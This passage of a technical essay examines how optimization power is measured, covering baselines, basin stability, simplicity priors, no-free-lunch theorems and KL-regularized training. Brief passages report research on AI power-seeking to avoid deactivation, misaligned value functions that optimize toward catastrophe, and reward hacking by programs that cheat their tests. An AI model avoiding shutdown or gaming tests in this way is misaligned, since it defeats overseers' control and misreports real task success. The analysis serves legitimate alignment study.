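The same review argued that the part of the definition about disturbances is redundant. By definition, a system will return if a disturbance leaves it inside its basin, and otherwise it won't. This is right for a single change to the system's state, but it doesn't cover repeated disturbances. A ball that someone kicks every second may never settle, even if every kick leaves it in the valley. The argument also doesn't determine which disturbances to test.

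Flint compares the ball in a valley with the same system plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but the robot can lift it over. Flint therefore treats the system with the robot as a stronger optimizer. The robot also adds weaknesses. Someone could cut a wire, scramble its code, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the top. If the robot merely breaks, the ball can still roll down by itself unless something is in the way, but a reversed robot leaves the ball farther from the bottom than it would be without a robot.

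Suppose each test consists of either a barrier or a random change to one memory cell. The ball alone fails at every barrier and has no memory to change. The robot gets the ball past 95% of barriers, and 1% of memory changes reverse its goal. The chance that the ball reaches the bottom depends on the mixture of tests:

| Share of tests that use a barrier | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
|---|---|---|
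| 0% | 100% | 99% |
| 1% | 99.00% | 98.96% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

The robot helps only if barriers make up more than about 1.04% of the tests. An observer who cares about landslides will call the system with the robot more robust, and one who cares about faulty memory chips will prefer the ball alone.

If one system survives every disturbance that another survives, it scores at least as high however the observer weights the disturbances. If each survives something that the other doesn't, some weights favour the first and others the second. The choice of baseline had the same effect when results were uncertain. Testing only the worst case doesn't help unless the observer limits the size of the disturbances, because every system fails if an adversary can do anything to it.

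### Eaters in the Game of Life

Some of these choices are easier to see in a world with simple rules. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) applies Flint's ideas to an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

Their definition of robustness uses a pattern p, a set of contexts C and a property P. The pattern is the arrangement of live cells under study, and a context is the rest of the board. The property is the target set of boards. The pattern is robust for P within C if, for every context in C, the board that starts with p in that context eventually reaches P. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds.

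Every disturbance is part of the board's starting state, so nobody has to change the board later. For example, a glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. To disturb another pattern after 400 steps, one can start the glider far enough away that it takes 400 steps to arrive.

An eater is a pattern that absorbs a glider and then returns to its original shape. If C contains boards with gliders heading for the eater, and P is the board with only the eater on it, the eater is robust for P within C. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to the ball in the valley. They compare a block, a square of four live cells, to the bottle cap, because the block is stable but easy to destroy.

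Commenters pointed out how narrow the eater's basin is. It absorbs gliders only along one diagonal, and possibly only in the right phase of their movement. A pattern called Eater 2 can absorb gliders along four neighbouring diagonals. A block recovers if someone deletes any one of its cells, but not if someone adds a live cell next to it. One commenter said it is an open problem whether any pattern can recover from a change to any single cell.

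In this framework, a pattern seems more like an optimizing system if C is large and P is small. But Krakovna and Kumar left "large" and "small" undefined because they found no clearly correct measure. They considered the number of patterns in a set, their average size, and the length of the shortest program that describes the set. The eaters show why counting doesn't work well. A glider can start at any distance, so a single diagonal already provides infinitely many contexts, and by cardinality four diagonals provide no more. To make the comparison possible, the observer has to choose a limit on the starting distance. With a limit of 1,000 cells, Eater 2 handles four times as many single-glider contexts as an eater that covers one diagonal, a difference of 2 bits.

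Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, since small groups of cells on it often die out. They withdrew the claim when they realized that every finite pattern would then qualify. A single live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so scattering such cells far from any pattern doesn't affect it.

The effect on a score can be very large. In an area of 300 by 300 cells, we can mark 10,000 places that are three cells apart in each direction. If we put live cells in any combination of these places and leave the rest of the area empty, they all die after one step. If a block sits some distance away, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ starting boards therefore lead to the same board with only the block on it, and the block gets a score of 10,000 bits although it does nothing. The empty cells raise the score in the same way as registers that a program resets to zero.

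One commenter was willing to call every finite pattern an optimizing system, and suggested treating parts of the board that can't affect each other as separate systems. The block's 10,000 bits would then be attributed to the empty area next to it. This works when the parts are far apart, but it requires a way to divide the board, which the definition had avoided by not separating an optimizer from its surroundings.

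Retargetability can also conflict with robustness. Krakovna and Kumar describe a pattern that works as a computer and reads its input from a row of cells. Changing the input gives the pattern a different target, so it is highly retargetable. But a context can also change the input, and then the pattern misses its original target.

### Basin stability

Physicists have a related numerical measure. The usual test of stability measures how fast a tiny disturbance dies away. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) uses a simple model of the Amazon rainforest to show that this test can miss a basin that is about to disappear. Let F be the share of land with forest cover. Trees spread at rate r and die at rate x, but they spread only if F is above a threshold, because forests produce some of the rain they need. Above the threshold, F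 settles at 1 − x/r. Below it, the forest dies out and leaves savanna.

With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at a cover of 0.8, and small disturbances die away at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. A drier climate raises the threshold but changes neither the cover nor the rate, so the usual test does not detect the danger. Yet if the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.7, losing an eighth of the trees is enough to destroy the forest.

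Menck and colleagues proposed measuring the basin itself. Since a basin can extend without limit, they first choose a reference region Q of possible states, then calculate

basin stability = volume of the part of Q inside the basin ÷ volume of Q

Basin stability is the probability that the system returns if a disturbance puts it at a random point in Q. If Q is the full range of forest cover from 0 to 1, the rising threshold lowers basin stability from 0.9 to 0.3.

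The score now depends on the reference region, much as it would on a baseline. If Q runs from 0 to 1, two forests with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.45 score 0.9 and 0.55. But if the worst plausible fire leaves a cover of 0.5, an observer might restrict Q to the range from 0.5 to 0.8, and both forests would then score 1.

In the paper's main experiment, Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 or more oscillators that can move in step. They estimated basin stability by starting each network from 500 random points in Q and counting how often it synchronized. As the connections became more random, the usual test, which uses tiny disturbances, rated the networks as easier to synchronize, but basin stability, which uses large ones, fell steeply. The two tests can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders.

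Menck and colleagues chose Q partly for practical reasons. With 500 starts, the sampling error is below a tenth of the result only if basin stability is above 1/6, so they advise choosing a Q that usually gives values above this level. They also tried other regions, including one whose volume is about 10⁹⁴ times smaller for 100 oscillators, and found no qualitative difference, which is good evidence for their conclusion about random connections. They state that basin stability contains no information about the disturbances a system will actually face, and they recommend weighting disturbances by how likely they are.

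*The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures* (2015) defines Q as the region that contains the "generic perturbations". It disturbs the phase and frequency of one node at a time, up to a maximum frequency change that the modeller sets. It leaves voltage undisturbed because one of the two models it compares has no voltage variable. If the grid cannot recover from any frequency change above the maximum, doubling the maximum halves the score, even though the grid is the same.

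### Basins with tentacles

In systems with many dimensions, even a reasonable picture of the basin can mislead. *Basins with Tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) studies a ring of 83 oscillators, each of which pulls its two neighbours towards its own phase. The ring can settle with all phases equal, or with phases that make one or more full turns around the ring. It has 41 such stable states, each with its own basin.

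Earlier researchers disagreed about the sizes of these basins. One group started the ring from random states and counted how often it ended up in each basin. Another measured how far the ring must be pushed to leave a basin, and treated the basin as a box of about that size. Both methods show that basins shrink as the number of turns rises, but at different rates. About one random start in 3,000 reached a state with six turns, whereas the box method implies that the basin of such a state is more than ten billion times smaller than that of the state with no turns.

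To find out why, Zhang and Strogatz pushed the ring in 1,000 random directions from each stable state and recorded the distance at which it first left the basin. They also measured how far random starting points were from the stable states they led to. These distances were larger, and the two ranges hardly overlapped, so most of each basin lay beyond the point where a push first leaves it. As a push grew stronger, the ring often left a basin and later re-entered it. Zhang and Strogatz compare such a basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the stable state and long tentacles that hold nearly all the volume. Boxes based on the first exits would cover at most about 10⁻³⁴ of all possible states, which is the fraction covered by a box that spans 39% of the range in each of 83 dimensions.

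They expect this shape to be common. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the whole space in each direction, filling 83 dimensions would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵, but the ring has only 41. So some basins must extend much further, and tentacles are the least restrictive way to do so.

*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) has since proved the octopus picture for a similar ring with a different rule for how neighbours pull on each other. The smallest push that can dislodge the state with no turns moves two neighbouring oscillators a quarter turn in opposite directions, and its length is 2.22 however many oscillators there are. A typical point in the basin is about 16.5 from that state with 83 oscillators, and about 181 with 10,000. The head's share of the basin's volume therefore shrinks towards zero as the ring grows. It is still unknown whether all of these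 results hold for the original ring.

Not every system with many parts has such basins. *Rare but stable* (2026) examines swarmalators, oscillators that also move through space, in a model where each one interacts with all the others. When a push exceeds a certain size, the chance of returning drops to zero, so the basin doesn't extend beyond its core. In such a system, the distance to the edge is a better guide to the basin's volume.

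*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) found that sampling random starting points gives meaningful estimates of basin stability even when the boundary between basins is fractal, but does not reliably do so when a basin is riddled with holes that belong to another basin.

*Rare but stable* found that points far out in a basin of the ring are fragile, since a small second push sends half of them to a different stable state. An observer who tests the ring with one large push will count all of these points as recoveries, but adding a small push before the ring settles will turn about half of them into failures.

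## Can a principle fix the baseline and the ordering for every observer?

The choice of a baseline, an ordering or a reference region would matter much less if a general principle settled it the same way for everyone. Such a principle should give a score that stays the same when someone describes the same outcomes in different units or terms. Observers should agree on the score and be able to calculate or at least estimate it. Things that are plainly not optimizers, such as a stone or a cooling cup of coffee, should not score highly.

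### Symmetry and maximum entropy

The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which treats outcomes as equally likely if an observer has no reason to expect one more than another. On its own, it gives probabilities that depend on how the outcomes are described, as in the earlier example of cubes measured by side, area or volume. In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a stricter rule that an observer who has the same information in two versions of a problem must assign the same probabilities in both.

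Jaynes applied the rule to a puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord, so a chord that long counts for 1, 1.58 or 2 bits. Jaynes imagined someone throwing long straws at the circle from far away. The puzzle doesn't give the circle's exact size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle is a little larger or further to the left, and only 1/2 meets this condition.

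Symmetry also settles the probabilities for a fair die or a roulette wheel, but it helps only partly with the cubes. An observer who doesn't know the unit of length should give sides of 1 to 2 the same probability as sides of 10 to 20. The score is then the same whether the observer uses side, area or volume. But the rule can't cover every size down to zero, because the probabilities would add up to infinity, so someone has to set a smallest size. A cube with 0.9 times the maximum side scores 4.45 bits if the largest possible side is 10 times the smallest, and 7.03 bits if it is a million times the smallest. Many other problems have no useful symmetry, as when the possible outcomes are a sock in a drawer and a sock on a lamp.

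Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy, under which observers who know some facts but not the whole distribution should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the facts. Suppose eight outcomes have values from 1 to 8, and the average without an optimizer is 3. The maximum-entropy distribution then makes each outcome about 73% as likely as the one below it, and achieving the second-best outcome scores 3.7 bits, compared with 2 bits if all eight were equally likely. Observers who accept the same facts will agree on this figure. For continuous outcomes, however, entropy depends on a reference distribution, so observers must still choose between side and volume.

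The principle of indifference also gives high scores to things that are not optimizers. If 20 objects are equally likely to be anywhere in the air of a room, the chance that all of them lie in the lowest tenth of its height is 1 in 10²⁰. If lower is better, gravity scores 66.4 bits, the same as the robot scored for tidying 20 objects. If an observer adds the temperature and the objects' weights as known facts, the maximum-entropy distribution puts everything on the floor. This fixes the problem, but it requires the observer to decide that gravity belongs in the baseline.

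### The volume measure of physics

Physics seems to offer a baseline that nobody has to choose, based on the volume of positions and momenta in Liouville's theorem. This volume is the same in all the coordinate systems physicists use for such problems, so treating equal volumes as equally likely avoids the trouble with the cubes.

With this baseline, a closed system that evens out scores almost nothing, as the metal bar did on the finer count. But a part of a system that loses energy to its surroundings can have an enormous score. For example, when a quarter of a litre of coffee cools from 80 to 20 degrees, its entropy falls by about 195 joules per kelvin. The volume of states open to the coffee halves about 2 × 10²⁵ times, so if cooler is better, cooling scores about 2 × 10²⁵ bits. The figure is so large because the coffee contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and each contributes about 2.4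 bits.

If we include the air in the room, the score drops to about 1 bit. The air gains more entropy than the coffee loses, and the coffee is close to room temperature in nearly all the states available to the coffee and air together. Two physicists who agree about every molecule can therefore get scores that differ by 25 orders of magnitude if they draw the system's boundary in different places.

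We could also use physics to predict what the coffee would do if nobody interfered. It would cool anyway, so it would score close to zero. This is the right answer, but the baseline is again the room without the robot. The laws of physics can't determine that baseline without a starting state and a decision about what to leave out.

### A universal simplicity prior

Another candidate gives each outcome x a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of x. This is the simplicity prior that Kosoy's measure can use for policies. It applies to anything a computer can describe, but someone has to choose the universal machine, a computer that can run any program, on which to measure the lengths. By the invariance theorem, two universal machines U and V are like two languages for describing goals, in that the lengths they give differ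 by at most a constant c:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

A constant can still be large enough to reverse an ordering. Suppose c is 300 bits, and one outcome's description is 20 bits shorter than another's on machine U. On machine V, each length can differ by up to 300 bits in either direction, so the first outcome's description could be anywhere from 620 bits shorter to 580 bits longer than the second's. Tail scores can also change order. The two machines' weights can differ by a factor of up to 2³⁰⁰, which can shift each score by up to 300 bits, so only a lead of more than 600 bits is certain to remain.

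The theorem is more useful for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that a predictor based on a simplicity prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a program can generate, and that using a different machine changes this limit only by a constant. After enough data, the constant hardly matters. But an observer who scores a single outcome has no further data to make up for a bad choice of machine.

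The effect is easiest to see in a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. It adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment a program can produce, and gives simpler environments more weight:

Intelligence of π = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ · V(π, μ), where u is the program for environment μ

V(π, μ) is policy π's expected reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any environment we choose, some universal machine makes a policy's overall score depend almost entirely on that environment. On that machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, which therefore gets a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never finish. Any other program needs n + 1 zeros in front of it to run.

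If the favoured environment is noughts and crosses and n is 10, all other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1000. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly but can do nothing else scores at least 0.5, while one that excels at everything else but always loses at noughts and crosses scores less than 0.001.

Leike and Hutter obtained starker results with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a simplicity prior. AIXI has the highest possible intelligence if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI's prior. But some machines give AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, under which departing from a certain policy probably means zero reward forever. As long as that policy earns more than some small reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the prediction is wrong. If the policy is a bad one, AIXI's score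 can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Some machines also give a policy of doing nothing a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive natural weights for universal machines from the length of the programs they need to imitate each other, but no stable set of weights exists. One could accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs, but as Leike and Hutter note, one must then choose the reference machine. The requirement also excludes less than it seems to. If the dogmatic AIXI gives up its policy only when it expects a reward below 1/1000, its machine needs just 10 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs.

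*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the choice of prior as a reason AIXI may never learn to act optimally, and suggests adding exploration. This could improve the agent, but an observer would still have to choose which machine to use for the measure. Also, no program can calculate K(x) for every x, and compressing a description of x gives only an upper bound on K(x).

### A fall in complexity

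In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair suggested using complexity without a prior. In Altair's view, a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling. An ice cube, for example, is less complex than the same amount of liquid water. Altair was still working on the mathematics. The proposal would provide both a score and an ordering, since simpler states would always rank higher.

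The drop in complexity is closely related to the tail measure with a uniform baseline. A typical string of n bits has no description much shorter than n bits. Fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ strings have descriptions of k bits or less, so the chance that a random n-bit string is this simple is below 2ᵏ⁺¹⁻ⁿ. If a process turns a typical string into one with a k-bit description, the string's complexity falls by about n − k bits, and the tail score of the result under the ordering "simpler is better" is at least n − k − 1 bits.

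Ranking simpler states higher also gives high scores to the wrong things. When 18 grams of water freeze, the entropy falls by about 3.8 bits per molecule, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits in total, so by this measure a freezing puddle is a far stronger optimizer than any chess program. Overwriting a terabyte of compressed video with zeros lowers the disk's complexity by about 8 trillion bits, while writing a novel on a blank disk raises it. "Simpler is better" is only one ordering among many, although some optimizers do make things simpler.

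### Averaging over all goals

An observer who can't justify any one ordering can't rank search methods by averaging over all of them. David Wolpert and William Macready showed why in the 1990s with their no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns methods that learn about a problem only by trying options and seeing how good each one is. An objective function assigns a value to every option. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that, on average over all possible objective functions, any two such methods perform equally well and no better than random search, provided that they are deterministic and never try the same option twice.

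If three options can each be worth 0 or 1, there are eight possible objective functions. Any method that tries two different options finds a 1 for exactly six of the eight. It doesn't matter which option the method tries first or how it uses the result, because when every function counts equally, we can't infer anything about the other options from the value of one.

Hibbard proved a similar result for agents in environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a program that learns quickly and one that repeats the same action forever both score 1/2.

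*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharper theorem, under which all methods tie on a set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. With three options, each worth 0 or 1, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions meet this condition. With five options, only 63 of about 4.3 billion do. Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that practical problems form such sets. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) adds that for functions of real numbers, the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

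An average over realistic goals can therefore distinguish good search methods from bad ones, but someone has to decide which goals are realistic. Wolpert argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that anyone who claims one method is superior must justify a particular distribution over objective functions. Averaging over all such distributions doesn't help, because a method that does better than another under some of them does correspondingly worse under the rest. Hibbard's own solution was to generate environments with short programs in an ordinary programming language that includes numerical operations, so that they would resemble the physical world. This is reasonable, but it relies on what we already know about the world.

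Counting goals can still tell us which actions suit many of them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids deactivation. In a simple illustration, a machine can switch itself off or stay on and reach one of three other end states. If each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, 3/4 of the goals favour staying on. But this fraction depends on how we divide up the end states. If we count ten switched-off positions as separate end states, and each of the 13 is equally likely to be the best, only 3/13 of the goals favour staying on.

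### Claims that hold for every baseline

One can avoid choosing a baseline by looking for statements that are true under every baseline. The earlier comparison between two optimizers that each produce one outcome for certain is an example. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the same strategy to study what happens when an AI system optimizes for something slightly different from human values.

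They define an optimizer as a rule Ω that takes a starting distribution p, a value function g (the target) and a number k (the optimizing power), and returns a new distribution Ω_k(g, p) over the states of the world. The starting distribution must not rule out any state. The rule must also meet four conditions:

1. With zero power, the distribution stays the same.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as power rises.
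3. As power grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any value below the target's upper limit approaches 1.
4. As power grows without limit, the expected value of the target approaches that upper limit.

For bounded value functions, the third and fourth conditions are equivalent. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic for the human value function f if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, the expected value of f approaches its lowest possible value as k grows without limit. A weaker version, η-catastrophic, requires only that the expected value of f end up no higher than some level η, where η is below the highest possible value of f.

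Their Theorem 4.1 deals with a finite world X whose states have values from 0 to 1. Before the system is put to use, a test checks that g and f disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose that f is not constant and that no state has the perfect value of 1. Then a catastrophic g can pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1/|X|

where |X| is the number of states. To see why, take the state that humans like least and let g give it a value of 1, while agreeing with f everywhere else. Only one state differs, so g passes the test, but every optimizer eventually concentrates all the probability on that state. If β is below 1/|X|, only f itself can pass.

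In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent assigns the same values, except that it values the crash at 1. The theorem guarantees disaster as optimization power goes to infinity, whatever the starting distribution, but at any finite power the outcome depends heavily on that distribution. The table uses one of the paper's optimizers, the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state by eᵏᵍ and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

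| Power k | Human value if all four states start out equally likely | Human value if a crash starts out at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.873 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.844 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In the last column, the other three states start out equally likely. Moderate optimization then makes things better for humans, and the crash becomes the most likely result only when k is above about 127. Judging whether a system of a given strength is dangerous therefore requires the starting distribution that the definition was designed to do without.

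The parameter k doesn't provide a common scale of strength either. The definition allows an optimizer that goes straight to the top state whenever k is above zero, so two optimizers with k = 1 can have very different effects.

The test also involves a baseline, because it gives every state equal weight. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and β must be below 1/1024 to exclude every catastrophic g. Listing the same situations in finer detail would lower this limit. A second theorem, for continuous worlds, avoids this by showing that catastrophic value functions can pass however strict the test is and whatever probability density it uses to sample states. Both theorems concern only whether such functions exist. To assess how likely training is to produce one, Cross and colleagues consider a simplicity prior, but they acknowledge that its probabilities depend on the choice of universal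 machine.

### A baseline fixed by an experiment

Functional information is a version of the tail measure used in biology, and a laboratory procedure supplies its baseline. Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 to measure how much information a molecule needs to perform a task, and Robert Hazen and colleagues extended it to other complex systems in 2007. The functional information of a sequence is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of sequences that perform the task at least as well. A laboratory test of the task, such as measuring how strongly one molecule binds to another, provides the ordering.

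To estimate such a fraction, Anthony Keefe and Szostak made a pool of about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 random amino acids in a row, and looked for proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated in 2001 that about 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins bind ATP, which is 36.5 bits. Nobody could test all of the roughly 10¹⁰⁴ sequences of this length, but a random sample is enough to estimate how common binding is.

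This baseline avoids many of the earlier problems. Renaming the amino acids doesn't affect what is in the test tube, and a second laboratory can repeat the experiment. The score still depends on the procedure. If binding required a certain amino acid in four places, binding proteins would be 16 times as common in a pool with twice as much of that amino acid, and the score would fall by 4 bits. A stricter test of binding would raise the score.

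*Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) simulates a primitive cell that needs a short strand of genetic material to help run its metabolism. There are far too many possible strands to test, so the calculation covers only 160. The functional information needed for a viable cell is 1.34 bits, which means that about 63 of the 160 strands work. Because the pool is so small, no strand could score more than 7.3 bits, however rare its abilities are among all possible strands.

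Random pools also can't reveal very rare functions. A pool of 6 × 10¹² proteins is unlikely to contain even one with a function much rarer than 1 in 10¹³, or 43 bits. Functional information also doesn't depend on how a molecule was produced, so a protein that natural selection refined over millions of years scores the same as one that arose by luck and works equally well.

The table compares all the candidates.

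| Candidate | Same under any description? | Do observers agree? | Can they estimate it? | Low scores for non-optimizers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and maximum entropy | Only where a symmetry applies | If they accept the same facts | Often | No (gravity) |
| Volume in physics | In standard coordinates | If they draw the same boundary | For simple systems | No (cooling coffee) |
| Simplicity prior | Up to a constant | Up to a constant | Only roughly | Not on every machine |
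| Fall in complexity | Up to a constant | Up to a constant | Only roughly | No (a freezing puddle) |
| Average over all goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, everything ties |
| Claims for every baseline | Mostly | Yes | They give no figure | They give no score |
| Experimental pool | Yes | If they use the same procedure | Up to about 40 bits | Scores the result, not the process |

### Subjective, or relative like velocity?

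None of these candidates gives a useful figure without some choice by the observer. Researchers studying the related idea of agency disagree about what follows from such choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that it can be measured only relative to a reference frame. A frame specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables one uses to decide whether it causes its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

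A person's stick can be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A fixed rule that links each input to an output is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary. They show convincingly that an observer has to make them, but not that all the options are equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame and don't formally define one.

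Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. For example, a tennis player's behaviour may fit both the goal of winning a match and the goal of winning it by a certain margin. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These examples are good reasons to specify a goal precisely. But two observers who use the same model and goal will calculate the same fit, so the score is subjective only in the sense that they could have chosen a different model or goal.

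A relational view fits this better. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) accepts that measures of agency depend on choices such as the time horizon and what counts as outside the system, but denies that this makes them an arbitrary effect of the observer. One of the paper's simulations shows that an observer's description can still be wrong. It measures a system's control as the largest amount of information that its actions could carry about what happens outside it. An outside schedule determines everything the system does, so the correct model gives 0 bits of control. A model that mistakes the schedule for the system's own choices gives 1 bit.

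Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also define agents relative to stated inputs: a utility function and a standard of rationality. Once these are fixed, whether something qualifies as an agent is a matter of fact. Any variable qualifies if its utility function is constant, because everything it could do is then equally good. They therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behaviour must differ between at least two sets of circumstances.

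*DiFrisco and Gawne response*, an essay on the science writer Philip Ball's website, defends agency as a genuine property of living things. It compares agency to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. The comparison also suits the relational view, because boiling points are objective even though they depend on pressure. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest.

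Velocity is another such quantity. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second moves at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Similarly, the robot's scores of 11 bits and 66 bits are both correct relative to their baselines. But adding the train's speed converts every passenger's velocity, whereas no single number converts all optimization scores from one baseline to another, because each outcome's tail probability can change by a different factor. A change of baseline can also reverse the ranking of two optimizers whose results are uncertain, while the difference between two passengers' velocities is the same relative to the train or the ground.

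The relational view is therefore right that a score is objective once its inputs are stated, but it gives no way to choose them. Abel and colleagues suggest that a frame's predictive power might be a criterion, following Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. This could help to choose an ordering but not a baseline, because the distribution that best predicts whether the room will be tidy is the builder's full forecast, which already includes the robot and so gives the robot a score of 0.01 bits.

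## Does training give an AI system a natural baseline?

Engineers who train a language model towards a goal usually keep a copy from before that training, which can serve as a baseline that the room-tidying robot lacked. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions, please users or complete tasks. If p is taken from the base model's probabilities, a score measures what the further training added.

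Using the base model as the baseline removes several of the earlier difficulties. Nobody has to find an agent inside the system and imagine the system without it, because anyone with access to the base model can run it. Two observers with the same model file get the same probabilities, even for texts too rare to turn up in any sample. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a text whose probability under the comparison model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, which corresponds to 1,933 bits. By contrast, nobody could rerun the room enough times to confirm even the robot's 66 bits.

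### Training as reweighting

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. For a chatbot, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the model it started from. Let g(x) be the reward for output x, π(x) the trained model's probability of producing it, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

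E_π[g] − β · KL(π‖p)

with the KL divergence in nats. The best possible π is an exponentially tilted version of the base model:

p_k(x) = p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Z, where k = 1/β

Z is the sum of p(y) · e^(k·g(y)) over all outputs y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for g(x) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β · (ln Z − KL(π‖p_k))

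Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals p_k. The Boltzmann optimizer of Cross and colleagues has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

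The number k does not by itself measure optimization power, because it depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a base model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, and success earns 1 point and failure 0. Tilting then multiplies the odds of success by eᵏ, so k = 9.10 raises the success rate to 90%. If success earns 100 points instead, k = 0.091 produces the same model. The KL divergence from the base model is 8.50 bits in both cases, which makes it a better candidate for a measure.

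As k grows, the tilted model approaches the base model filtered to its successes. The filtered model lies 9.97 bits from the base, the same as the tail score of a success. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training with a KL penalty can't use the filtered model as its direct target, because KL(π‖filtered) is infinite for any model that ever fails. Swapping the two distributions, as in Garrabrant's measure, makes the divergence finite.

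Tilting also preserves the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves this for reward hacking, where a model earns the reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Suppose a tenth of the base model's successes on a prompt are hacks, such as programs that pass their tests by cheating. In the ideal tilted model, a tenth of the successes are still hacks, but if tilting raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90%, hacks go from 0.01% of all outputs to 9%. In real training, one network serves all prompts, which can suppress or amplify the hacking.

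### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also optimize without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. If there are no ties, we can calculate the KL divergence and the average tail score without knowing anything about the task.

Let U be the tail probability of the chosen answer, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single random draw. For the best of N, one of the N draws has to land at U and the other N − 1 have to rank lower, so best-of-N produces an answer of that rank N · (1 − U)^(N−1) times as often as the base model does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. The average of ln(1 − U) is −1/N, so

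KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The tail score of a single draw averages 1 nat, as before, and follows an exponential distribution, like the lifetime of a bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment. The best draw has the highest score, so its average is like the time until the last of N such bulbs fails. The first failure takes 1/N on average, the next a further 1/(N − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last bulb. The average tail score is therefore the harmonic number

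H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which is also in nats. The table converts both to bits.

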